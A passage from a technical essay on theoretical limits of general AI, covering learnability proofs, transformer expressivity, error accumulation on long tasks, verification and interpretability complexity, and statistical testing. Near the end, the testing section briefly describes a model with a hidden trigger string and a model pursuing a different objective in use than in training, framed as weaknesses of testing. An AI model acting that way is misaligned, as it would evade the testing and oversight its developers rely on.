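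To show that something must be wrong, Guerzhoy applies the same proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "human behaviour" with "labels of ImageNet photographs" leaves the mathematics unchanged, because the only fact the proof uses about D is that it is easy to sample. The proof would then imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to do it in 2012.

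Guerzhoy gives a second example to answer the objection that the network's success was only practical and that classifying ImageNet could still be intractable in some formal sense. The task is to learn whether an image is brighter or darker than mid-grey. This is certainly tractable, because a learner only has to average the pixels and find the threshold, but the same proof would imply that it is intractable.

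The proof does not use the fact that human cognition is general. Van Rooij and colleagues might reply that these tasks are narrow, whereas human cognition is not, and they do stress that a system for a fixed problem such as chess is not a general AI. But the formal problem does not require generality. A distribution in which y depends only on brightness is as valid an instance as one in which y depends on everything a person knows. An argument based on generality would therefore need a different proof.

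Guerzhoy also rejects the claim that Ingenia's ideal conditions give a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task. Clean data and a low standard make the task easier, but having to handle every distribution makes it harder, and nobody has shown that these conditions make it easier overall.

Ingenia also has the disadvantage of learning only from random samples. Kearns and Valiant showed that finite automata are infeasible to learn from random examples if RSA is secure. But Dana Angluin proved in 1987 that a learner can find any finite automaton in polynomial time if it can ask about inputs of its choice and receives a counterexample whenever its guess is wrong. AI developers can likewise ask people questions and have them correct a model's answers. A hardness result for random samples may therefore not apply to a learner that can ask questions, although this does not prove that human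 behaviour is learnable.

### Can the proof be repaired?

One defence is that D is not completely arbitrary, because the theorem covers only distributions that a computer can sample in polynomial time. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has presented this as a significant restriction. It is reasonable if people produce their behaviour by feasible computations, but many distributions that look nothing like human behaviour also satisfy it. In some, people would regularly utter strings that break every rule of grammar. In others, each response would be the output of a cryptographic hash function, which nobody can feasibly reverse. Guerzhoy says that proving that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary in some interesting sense would be a notable result, but van Rooij and colleagues do not provide such a proof.

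Guerzhoy identifies three barriers to a better proof. One is that it would need an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Such a definition would have to specify, for example, how people choose chess moves, which depends on the rules of the game and much else. Nobody can verify a reduction to a problem that is described only informally, except perhaps by experiment, and the result would then not be a purely mathematical proof.

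The second barrier arises when we try to avoid the first by finding a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. Ciphers are an obvious candidate. Van Rooij and colleagues note that people with pen and paper can in principle compute any computable function, so someone could encrypt messages by hand. The messages and their encrypted versions would then belong to the distribution of human behaviour, and no feasible method could learn to predict one from the other.

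Guerzhoy doubts that this would show much. Most people can't carry out a complicated algorithm in their heads, so they write down the intermediate steps. If the training data includes those steps, learning may be much easier, as it is for parity. If someone removes them, the problem may be hard only because they are missing. An extreme example is a person who encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. Nobody can predict the result without the pad, but this is no reason to think that machines cannot be intelligent. Guerzhoy adds that people may mostly carry out known algorithms, in which case the training data could include working code for them.

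Whether the key is part of the situation also matters. If a person receives both the key and instructions for using it, a system needs to learn to follow instructions and does not have to discover the key. If the key is secret, other people cannot predict the encrypted messages either, so a general AI does not need to.

The third barrier is inductive bias. A proof of intractability would have to show that no feasible learner suits human behaviour as convolutional networks suit natural images. Guerzhoy acknowledges that researchers may never find such a learner, but nobody has proved that they cannot.

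Even a successful repair would apply only to systems that learn by imitating people. Some AI systems also learn from rewards for correct answers, and these could match human abilities while behaving quite differently from people. Van Rooij and colleagues allow Ingenia to use any method but still judge the result by whether it behaves as people do.

### Evolution and childhood

Guerzhoy's dilemma, described earlier, is that if producing human-level intelligence is intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. The second possibility is not absurd, since people can only find themselves on a planet where the event happened. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to accept that the unlikely event occurred.

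A third possibility follows from Guerzhoy's own point about SAT. Evolution only had to produce intelligent animals in one kind of environment, not solve every instance of a general problem. That one instance may have been easy, or small enough for billions of years of natural selection to solve. So we can accept both P ≠ NP and an ordinary account of human origins. But anyone who claims that general AI is infeasible then has to explain why engineers face a harder task than the one evolution solved.

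Some psychologists explain how people cope with intractable problems by saying that evolution gave them a set of fast shortcuts suited to their environment. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), Patricia Rich and colleagues, including van Rooij, reply that this explanation must also show how evolution found a good set. They formalised this search for several theories of the mind and found that it is intractable too, so the explanation only moves the difficulty from thinking to evolution.

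This is a good objection to a theory that doesn't explain how the shortcuts evolved. It also applies to engineers who hope to find a well-adapted architecture by searching, because the general form of that search may be infeasible. But it doesn't show that the search is infeasible in the environments where people evolved. The results are again about the worst case over many possible environments, and natural selection only needs improvements that help an animal survive and reproduce, not the best possible set of shortcuts or a method that works in every environment.

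Childhood resembles Ingenia's task more closely than evolution does. Children learn to talk and behave like the people around them, partly by observing them, and they probably hear fewer than 100 million words in their first 13 years. Since van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is a computation, they should accept that a child's brain runs some feasible learning procedure that succeeds on this distribution. The child could not learn to predict the labels in Hirahara's construction from examples, at least without being taught linear algebra. A learner can therefore master human behaviour without solving the problem that the theorem proves intractable.

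Children have advantages that Ingenia may lack. They can ask questions, act and see what happens, and they start with a brain that evolved for this kind of learning. The human genome contains about 3.1 billion base pairs, at two bits each, so it holds at most 6.2 billion bits. That is less than 0.04% of the size of a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters. The genome does not completely describe a newborn's brain, because the cell that reads it and the mother's body also contribute. But its size suggests that a good starting point for learning need not be very large. Nobody can find one by trying all strings of that length, and we cannot infer from evolution's success or the Ingenia theorem how long a more intelligent search would take.

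## What transformers can compute, and how their errors add up

Even if training can find suitable parameters, the trained system must be able to carry out the computations that people do. Today's leading language models are transformers, and theorists have proved limits on transformers that hold for any parameters. Some critics also argue that language models must fail at long tasks, either because the tasks need more computation than a model performs or because small errors add up.

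### A fixed number of rounds

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list by adding a weighted average of information from that token and those before it. A small network then processes each list separately.

Each layer processes all the tokens at once, which makes transformers efficient to train on thousands of chips. But the number of layers is fixed, so a model with 100 layers performs 100 rounds of computation before it outputs the next token, however hard the question is.

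Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input and the depth stays fixed. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1, and the depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output.

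The proof converts each layer into such a circuit. The hardest part is the average in attention, which requires adding n numbers. Threshold gates can do this at a fixed depth if each number's length in bits is proportional to log n. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth. David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical.

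Many useful tasks are in TC⁰, including multiplication, sorting and parity. A transformer can therefore represent parity, although gradient descent cannot learn it efficiently.

Suppose a ball is hidden under one of five cups and someone swaps the cups, two at a time. Tracking the ball is probably outside TC⁰. By a theorem that David Barrington proved in the 1980s, a TC⁰ method that worked for any number of swaps could also evaluate any logical formula. Most complexity theorists doubt that this is possible at a fixed depth. Deciding whether a map of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another is probably outside TC⁰ too.

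Nobody has proved that these tasks are outside TC⁰. It is still unknown whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of all tractable problems (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*).

The limit also concerns inputs of unbounded length, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. Any two successive swaps or rearrangements of the cups can be combined into one rearrangement. If each layer can combine neighbouring pairs, 20 layers are enough for about a million swaps, so a large model could in principle follow the ball through that many in one pass.

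### What written steps add

The TC⁰ limit applies to a single pass. When a language model writes a chain of thought, each token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens performs 1,000 passes in sequence. In the cup game, it can write down the ball's position after every swap, so it can work out each new position from just the previous position and the latest swap.

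Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much writing out intermediate steps helps. If the number of steps grows only as log n, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to n, the model can follow the cups through any number of swaps. If it can grow as any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

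To prove the last result, they show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has no tape, but it can reconstruct the symbol that the machine reads next:

1. Adding up all the past moves gives the machine's current position.
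2. Attention finds the most recent step at which the machine was in that position.
3. The token for that step contains the symbol the machine left there. (If there is no such step, the symbol is still the original one.)

A small network then looks up what the machine does next. Conversely, an ordinary computer can carry out polynomially many passes in polynomial time, so a transformer that makes that many passes can solve only problems in P.

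The construction uses a simplified form of attention and a slightly modified architecture. But Kolaitis and Sengupta also report a 2026 proof that transformers with standard attention can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

This largely removes the circuit limit as an obstacle to general AI. If human abilities take only polynomial time, as the tractable cognition thesis suggests, then some transformer with chain of thought can represent them. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find it. It may also need too many steps to be practical. Their method for the one-way streets takes on the order of n² steps, or 100 million for a map described in 10,000 tokens, although a shorter method may exist.

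### Combining two facts

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) found a limit on a single transformer layer that does not depend on any unproven assumption. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of n people and the professions of n people, then asks for the profession of John's mother. Answering requires composing two functions, "mother of" and "profession of".

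Each of the layer's H attention heads computes a weighted sum of information from the tokens and divides it by the sum of the weights. In each head, the list of professions contributes only d numbers to the weighted sum and one number to the sum of the weights. If each number has p bits, the layer can use at most H(d + 1)p bits of information from the list.

The layer has to compute these sums before it has identified John's mother, so they must contain enough information to answer for anyone on the list. If there are also n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and it takes n log₂ n bits to distinguish them. The layer must therefore make mistakes whenever

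n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p.

For a layer the size of those in GPT-3, with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the right-hand side is about 198,000 bits. Such a layer cannot always be right when there are more than about 14,400 people. With 30,000 people and randomly chosen lists, it must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

A second layer can avoid the problem, because the first can identify the mother and the second look up her profession. A model with chain of thought can also avoid it by writing down the mother's name first. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not carry over to several layers, but they prove that a single layer may need many written steps for a long series of compositions. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), by Chen, Peng and Wu, extends the limit to models with L layers that must compose L functions in sequence.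 *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar limit for a single layer of a state-space model, an alternative to the transformer, so changing the architecture may not help.

Peng and colleagues also show that computing one pass through any fixed number of layers takes very little working memory. A transformer therefore cannot solve large instances of 2-SAT in one pass unless two memory-limited complexity classes, L and NL, are equal, which most theorists doubt. An ordinary algorithm solves 2-SAT quickly, step by step, and a transformer can do the same by writing out the steps.

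People have similar limits. They can't combine two facts from a list of 30,000 names after a single glance, but they can look up someone's mother and then her profession.

### Tasks that cost more than the model's own computation

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that a language model cannot do a task that takes more computation than the model performs. Processing N tokens takes roughly N² · d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. They measured a small Llama model, which used 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt regardless of its content.

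They conclude that if a prompt contains a task that takes on the order of n³ steps or more, where n is less than N, the model will "unavoidably hallucinate". The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. According to the theorem, computers can solve more problems with substantially more time, so some problems are out of reach for any method that takes only N² · d steps.

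The theorem is correct, but a model can do more computation than N² · d because it performs another pass for each token it writes. The Llama model used about 6.4 billion operations per token, so writing 10,000 tokens would take at least 64 trillion.

Some of Sikka and Sikka's examples also fail by their own standard. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the usual method takes n³ multiplications. But the prompt has to contain the matrices' 2n² numbers, so its length N is at least 2n², and N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. Another example is counting the strings of length k that a set of symbols can form. Listing them would take exponential time, but counting them does not require a list. For instance, ten symbols form 10⁶ strings of length six.

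Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, overcome the limit, partly because a single step may need more computation than one pass provides. The Turing machine construction avoids this problem by dividing any computation into steps small enough for one pass.

Their other reason is that a model can write far too few tokens for many tasks. This practical limit is real and rules out any task that takes exponential time on large inputs, but people cannot do those tasks either.

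They also argue that one AI agent cannot reliably check another's work, since checking can be as hard as doing the task. They say an agent would have to compare about 10¹⁷ routes to confirm that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest. That is true only if the agent can't use a better method. An algorithm that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 takes about 400 million steps for 20 cities. A laptop can do that in seconds, and a language model that can run code needs only to write the program.

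Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together, or models combined with other software, can do more than a single model can. So their argument applies at most to a single model with no tools and a limit on how much text it can write.

Even then, a model must use its steps well. *LLM Complexity* (2026) reports tests of five open models on 12 tasks, ranging from sorting to an NP-hard problem. The length of the models' answers was only weakly related to the tasks' worst-case running time. This may mean models often write too few steps for hard tasks, though worst-case growth rates are a poor guide to how much work a small instance takes.

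### When errors add up

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that language models become unreliable over long outputs even if each step is easy. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) summarises the argument, if each token has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that n tokens are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. The same formula applies to steps in a task:

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
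| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model with a 1% error rate per step completes a 1,000-step task with a probability of about 0.00004. But the table also shows that a model with a tenth of the error rate can do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success, so the formula does not set a fixed limit on task length.

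The formula assumes that errors are independent. In practice they can cluster, which may make success more likely. Suppose a model misunderstands its task in one run out of ten and gets 10% of the steps wrong in that run, but makes no errors in the other nine. Its average error rate is 1% per step, yet it completes 90% of its runs without error.

Dependence can also make things worse. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests that a model that has made a mistake may go on to produce more, because it continues the kind of text it has already written. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) contains a simple model of this effect, in which the error rate at step t is about

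q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹.

Here q is the error rate at the first step and c measures the effect of earlier errors. If q is 0.1% and c is 0.01, the error rate at step 500 is about 14%. These values are illustrative because nobody has fitted this model to data.

LeCun's formula also assumes that a model never corrects an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a more formal version of the argument, which explicitly assumes that later tokens never bring a wrong output closer to the right one. This is reasonable if every token has to match a reference text, but not for a calculation in which the model corrects an earlier mistake and reaches the right answer.

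Even imperfect checking makes long tasks much more likely to succeed. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong, but a check catches 99% of these errors and the model redoes those steps. The error rate falls to about 0.01%, and the probability of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to about 90%. Whether long tasks are feasible therefore depends on how often a system detects its errors, which only experiments can determine.

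### Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles above a certain size. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens.

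The best-known result concerns the Tower of Hanoi, for which n discs require at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Near the point of collapse, they also began to shorten their chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

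In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blames the design of the experiment. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for only 12 or 13 discs, and some models stopped early, remarking that the full list would be too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the complete list of 32,767 moves would take over 300,000. However, Lawsen ran only a few trials and acknowledges that the models collapsed well before the token limit.

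Lawsen also found that some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions, have no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross if the boat holds only three people. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted their analysis to smaller puzzles. They point out that models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the token limit cannot explain the Hanoi results, because the first wrong move came early. With eight discs, which take 255 moves, it typically came around move 40. Random sampling does not explain the errors either, because DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when it always chose the most likely token.

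*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the token-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs. But it solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

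These results do not fit LeCun's formula with a constant error rate. If a model solves 99% of puzzles with 31 moves, the formula predicts that it will solve about 92% of those with 255. The models did far worse, so their error rate must have increased with the size of the puzzle.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes that models fail on the Tower of Hanoi because many small random errors accumulate, not because their reasoning fails. Its experiments use ten discs with shuffled labels, so that models cannot rely on a memorised solution, and ask for only the first moves. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a model of accumulating errors. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a sharp collapse on the puzzle, in tests that included the newer GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Better models still have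 the problem when they have to write out every move without help.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using the small model GPT-4.1 mini. With one error per 1,000 moves, roughly the rate they found for short answers, an uncorrected run would succeed with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. Their system, MAKER, reduces errors in three ways:

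- Splitting: each call to the model asks for a single move. The prompt contains only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, so old mistakes and irrelevant text cannot accumulate.
- Voting: the system asks for the same move several times, until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes.
- Filtering: it discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these are more often wrong.

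If the right answer has probability p and there is one wrong alternative, the right answer wins the vote with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With an error rate of 1%, the vote goes wrong about once in a million steps if k = 3, and about once in 100 million if k = 4. The required lead k grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps, so the voting needed at each step increases very slowly as tasks get longer. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and the system made no errors.

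Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one, and if the model does not keep making the same mistake. In a preliminary test, the model attempted 10,000 moves twice and got none of them wrong both times. In the full run, mistakes coincided more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Filtering reduced the number of coinciding mistakes.

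The experiment refutes the claim that errors must ruin any sufficiently long task, but it does not show that a language model can complete an arbitrary task of a million steps. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined the steps, each of which had one right answer. For a task such as writing a long report, someone has to work out the steps, and two good answers rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to judge whether answers are equivalent, but that model could also make mistakes.

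For tasks that a program can do, running code is much faster than voting. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) found that language models took 10,000 to 350,000 times as long as ordinary programs on formal tasks and were much less reliable.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) compares how two leading models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, handle circuit problems of increasing depth with and without the option to run code. Without tools, Sol 5.6 solved all ten problems at depth 15 and Opus 4.8 solved six, but each solved 3% at depth 127 and at most 1% at depth 255. With tools, accuracy on the deep problems was about 88% or higher, even counting unfinished responses as failures. The models still had to write a correct program, but its length did not have to grow with the number of steps it carried out.

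## Characterising what a trained model will do

Anyone who wants to know in advance that a model will behave well in every situation must describe exactly the behaviour they want and then establish that the trained model behaves that way. Theorists have found limits on both steps, and some present them as limits on general AI itself.

### General at which tasks?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that calling a system generally intelligent is meaningless until we specify a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. It then defines general AI by nine conditions that depend on these choices. Breadth, for example, requires the system to reach a given score on all but a small share of tasks, and transfer requires that experience with some tasks improve its performance on others.

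The choice of tasks matters because a system that does well on task A and badly on task B passes if every task it is given is A and fails if every task is B. A system's lowest possible average score, over all mixtures of the tasks on a list, is its score on its worst task. If general intelligence were judged by this lowest score, people would not qualify, because everyone is very bad at something.

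Majumdar also concludes that an arbitrarily small change in the mixture can stop a system from being a general AI, but the proof does not support this. Suppose a system fails 1% of tasks and the definition tolerates 5%. If a task it always fails makes up a share η of a new mixture, its failure rate rises to 0.01(1 − η) + η. This exceeds 5% only if η is more than about 4%, so a very small change can disqualify only a system already close to the limit.

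Majumdar argues that predictions of when general AI will arrive are category errors unless they specify the tasks and the scoring. That is a fair complaint about vague predictions, but forecasters can meet it, for example by listing the tasks that people do at work, weighting them by the hours spent on each, and comparing the system with people who have the same time and tools. Legg and Hutter's measure instead gives more weight to simpler environments. Different choices may lead to different dates, but this doesn't prevent anyone from building a system that passes under every reasonable choice.

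### What behaviour may not reveal

Even for an agreed set of tasks, records of what people do may leave out much of how they do it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) is named for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. It lists metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, abductive reasoning (the leap to a new explanation), social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence. For example, if a writer notices a mistake and silently changes the plan, the finished text does not record this.

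Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a web application for practising three chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models could program a board with movable pieces but often chose illegal positions, which they could have caught with chess software the application already used. Mineault and colleagues suggest this happened because different mental processes can produce the same text, so a model trained on the text may learn a process that works differently in new situations. They propose also training on eye movements, people's spoken thoughts and brain recordings, with about 500 hours of recordings as a first milestone.

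Their evidence also includes the lengths of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person takes to do them. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time would be 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. The actual ratio is about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people, which suggests that people are better at recovering from their mistakes.

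This is a research proposal, not an impossibility proof. Mineault and colleagues expected that later models might fix the chess problem. They also report that the length of task the best models complete half the time rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 16 hours with Anthropic's Mythos, although the ratio hardly changed. So whatever the models lack has not stopped them from improving quickly.

### Rice's theorem

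The other problem is finding out what a given program will do. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it will ever print an insult. Given a program p and an input x, we can write a new program that runs p on x without showing the output, then prints an insult if p finishes. The new program prints an insult exactly when p halts on x, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

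Henry Gordon Rice published a general version in 1953. It covers every property of the function that a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it:

1. Suppose that a checker R always decides correctly whether a program has property P. We can assume that a program that runs forever on every input lacks P. (If it has P, we use the opposite property instead.)
2. Choose a program g that has P.
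3. Given p and x, write a program q that first runs p on x. If p finishes, q runs g on its own input and returns the result.
4. If p halts on x, q computes the same function as g and has P. If not, q never returns anything and lacks P. R's answer about q would therefore reveal whether p halts, so R cannot exist.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that the theorem concerns what programs do, not how they are written. A checker can easily tell whether a program's description has at most 100 states. The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program whose only instruction is to print the number 7 will never print an insult.

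### Checking one fixed network

Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to a fixed network with inputs of limited size, because a pass through such a network always finishes. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that if the input has L bits, we could run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and check every output. This method is correct but infeasible even for small images. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are about 10²³⁶ possible images.

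Majumdar overlooks this distinction when using Rice's theorem to argue that no program can certify general AI. The theorem's proof requires programs that can run forever, but Majumdar's agents have fixed amounts of time and memory. Melo and colleagues note that the problem can return when a model runs in a loop with no limit on the number of steps, as an AI agent might, and they propose imposing a limit.

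Checking a network might be feasible if some method were much faster than trying every input. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed why no such method is likely to work for all networks. They considered networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, and asked whether any input in a given range produces an output in a given range, such as an unsafe one. This problem is NP-complete, because a network can encode any SAT formula with three variables per clause:

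1. Each variable becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x.
2. A clause "a or b or c" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c). This is 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 otherwise.
3. The output is the sum of the clauses. If there are m clauses, the output can reach m only if some assignment satisfies them all.

We also have to keep the inputs from taking values strictly between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues' method for this allows some of those values, but the proof is easy to repair. The network can also compute x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each input x, and we can require the result to be zero. For x from 0 to 1, this happens only when x is 0 or 1.

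The same paper shows that checking can still be practical. Katz and colleagues analysed 45 networks from a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, and each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of cases. Their program lets a unit's input and output values break this rule temporarily, corrects them step by step, and considers both cases for a unit only when it has to. They used it to prove, for instance, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks.

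These networks are tiny compared with language models. The property is also unusually easy to state, since a few inequalities define "far enough away". Nobody has a similar formula for harmful advice, so even a very fast checker would have no precise property to check.

Transformers can be even harder to check. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a 2026 proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues that verifying even simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers in which each attention head picks out a single token. The hardest problems in EXPSPACE need exponential memory, so they are intractable even if P = NP. Großmann adds that such worst-case results do not make every system hard to verify, because nobody trains a network to encode difficult logic puzzles and developers can choose designs that are easier to check.

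### Explaining a single decision

We might ask why a model made a particular decision, without trying to verify everything it does. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard such questions are to answer for different types of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
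| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the smallest change to the input that reverses the decision? | Tractable | Tractable | NP-complete |
| Do these features guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? | Tractable | Tractable | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Tractable | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If we fix some features, how many inputs get a "yes"? | Tractable | #P-complete | #P-complete |

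Every entry other than "tractable" means that the problem is intractable under standard assumptions. A coNP-complete problem is as hard as confirming that a SAT formula has no solution, and a #P-complete one is as hard as counting the solutions. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem probably remains hard even for a computer that could solve any problem in NP in one step.

Suppose a bank uses a linear model to decide on loans. Each feature of the application adds a fixed amount to a score, so we can find the smallest change that gets a rejected application approved by changing the features with the largest effects first. In a neural network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, so we may have to try many combinations of changes.

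These results fit the common view that neural networks are harder to interpret than simpler models. But one of the questions is intractable even for decision trees, which are usually considered easy to understand, so computational complexity is an imperfect measure of how well people can understand a model. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is provisional and that they analysed only the worst case. A bank also doesn't have to find the smallest change that would get a rejected applicant approved, because it can suggest any modest change and run the model once to confirm that it works. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends this kind of analysis from single decisions to the overall logic of a model.

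### Finding the circuits inside a network

Many interpretability researchers search a network for a circuit, a small group of neurons that produces a certain behaviour by itself. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proved that deciding whether a circuit of a given size can reproduce a network's output is NP-complete for one input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all inputs together. Finding a circuit close to the minimum size is also intractable, and using a network with few layers does not remove the difficulty.

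An easier task is to find a circuit that reproduces the output for one input, along with one neuron whose removal would change that output. We can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. For 10,000 neurons, this takes at most 10,000 runs, whereas testing every possible circuit would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the circuit we end up with may contain thousands of neurons that contribute nothing.

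Adolfi and colleagues think that popular methods for finding circuits succeed at roughly this easier task. That would explain why researchers sometimes find a circuit that matches the network on their test data but not on other inputs. They say the hardness results "should not paralyze" the field, and recommend looking for other questions that are useful and tractable. For a single input, researchers could also translate the problem into SAT and use existing SAT solvers, which often work well in practice.

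Interpretability research is still far from fully explaining any large model. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced circuits in one of the company's language models and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Later that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to more limited methods that had proved useful. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts to find circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

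### What testing can establish

Developers who cannot verify a model can still test it. If the model fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, which is about 3. So if n trials produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. To show that a model fails less than once in ten million uses, we need 30 million trials without a failure. At one minute each, they would take 57 years on one copy of the model, or three weeks on 1,000 copies. If a single trial fails, the number required rises to about 47 million. Even this failure rate may be too high, since a model that people use a billion times a day could fail up to 100 times a day.

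The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the model. If they are not, the limit can be wrong, but we may be able to correct it. For example, if we know that no situation is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, then the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in testing, and 300 million successful trials would be enough. If some situations never occurred in testing, the trials give no limit on how often the model fails in them.

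Deliberate misuse is an extreme case. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt begins with a certain string of 12 letters. A random string of that length matches about once in 10¹⁷ attempts, so 30 million random tests would almost certainly miss the failure. An attacker who knew the string could trigger it every time. Melo and colleagues also mention that a large model might pursue the intended objective during training and a different one in use. Testers can look for such problems by choosing difficult cases instead of random ones. This finds failures faster, but the formula no longer gives the failure rate in ordinary use.

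### Computational irreducibility

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argues that we can find out what many processes will do only by running them or doing an equivalent amount of work. He calls this computational irreducibility, and his best-known examples are rows of black and white cells that change by a fixed rule.

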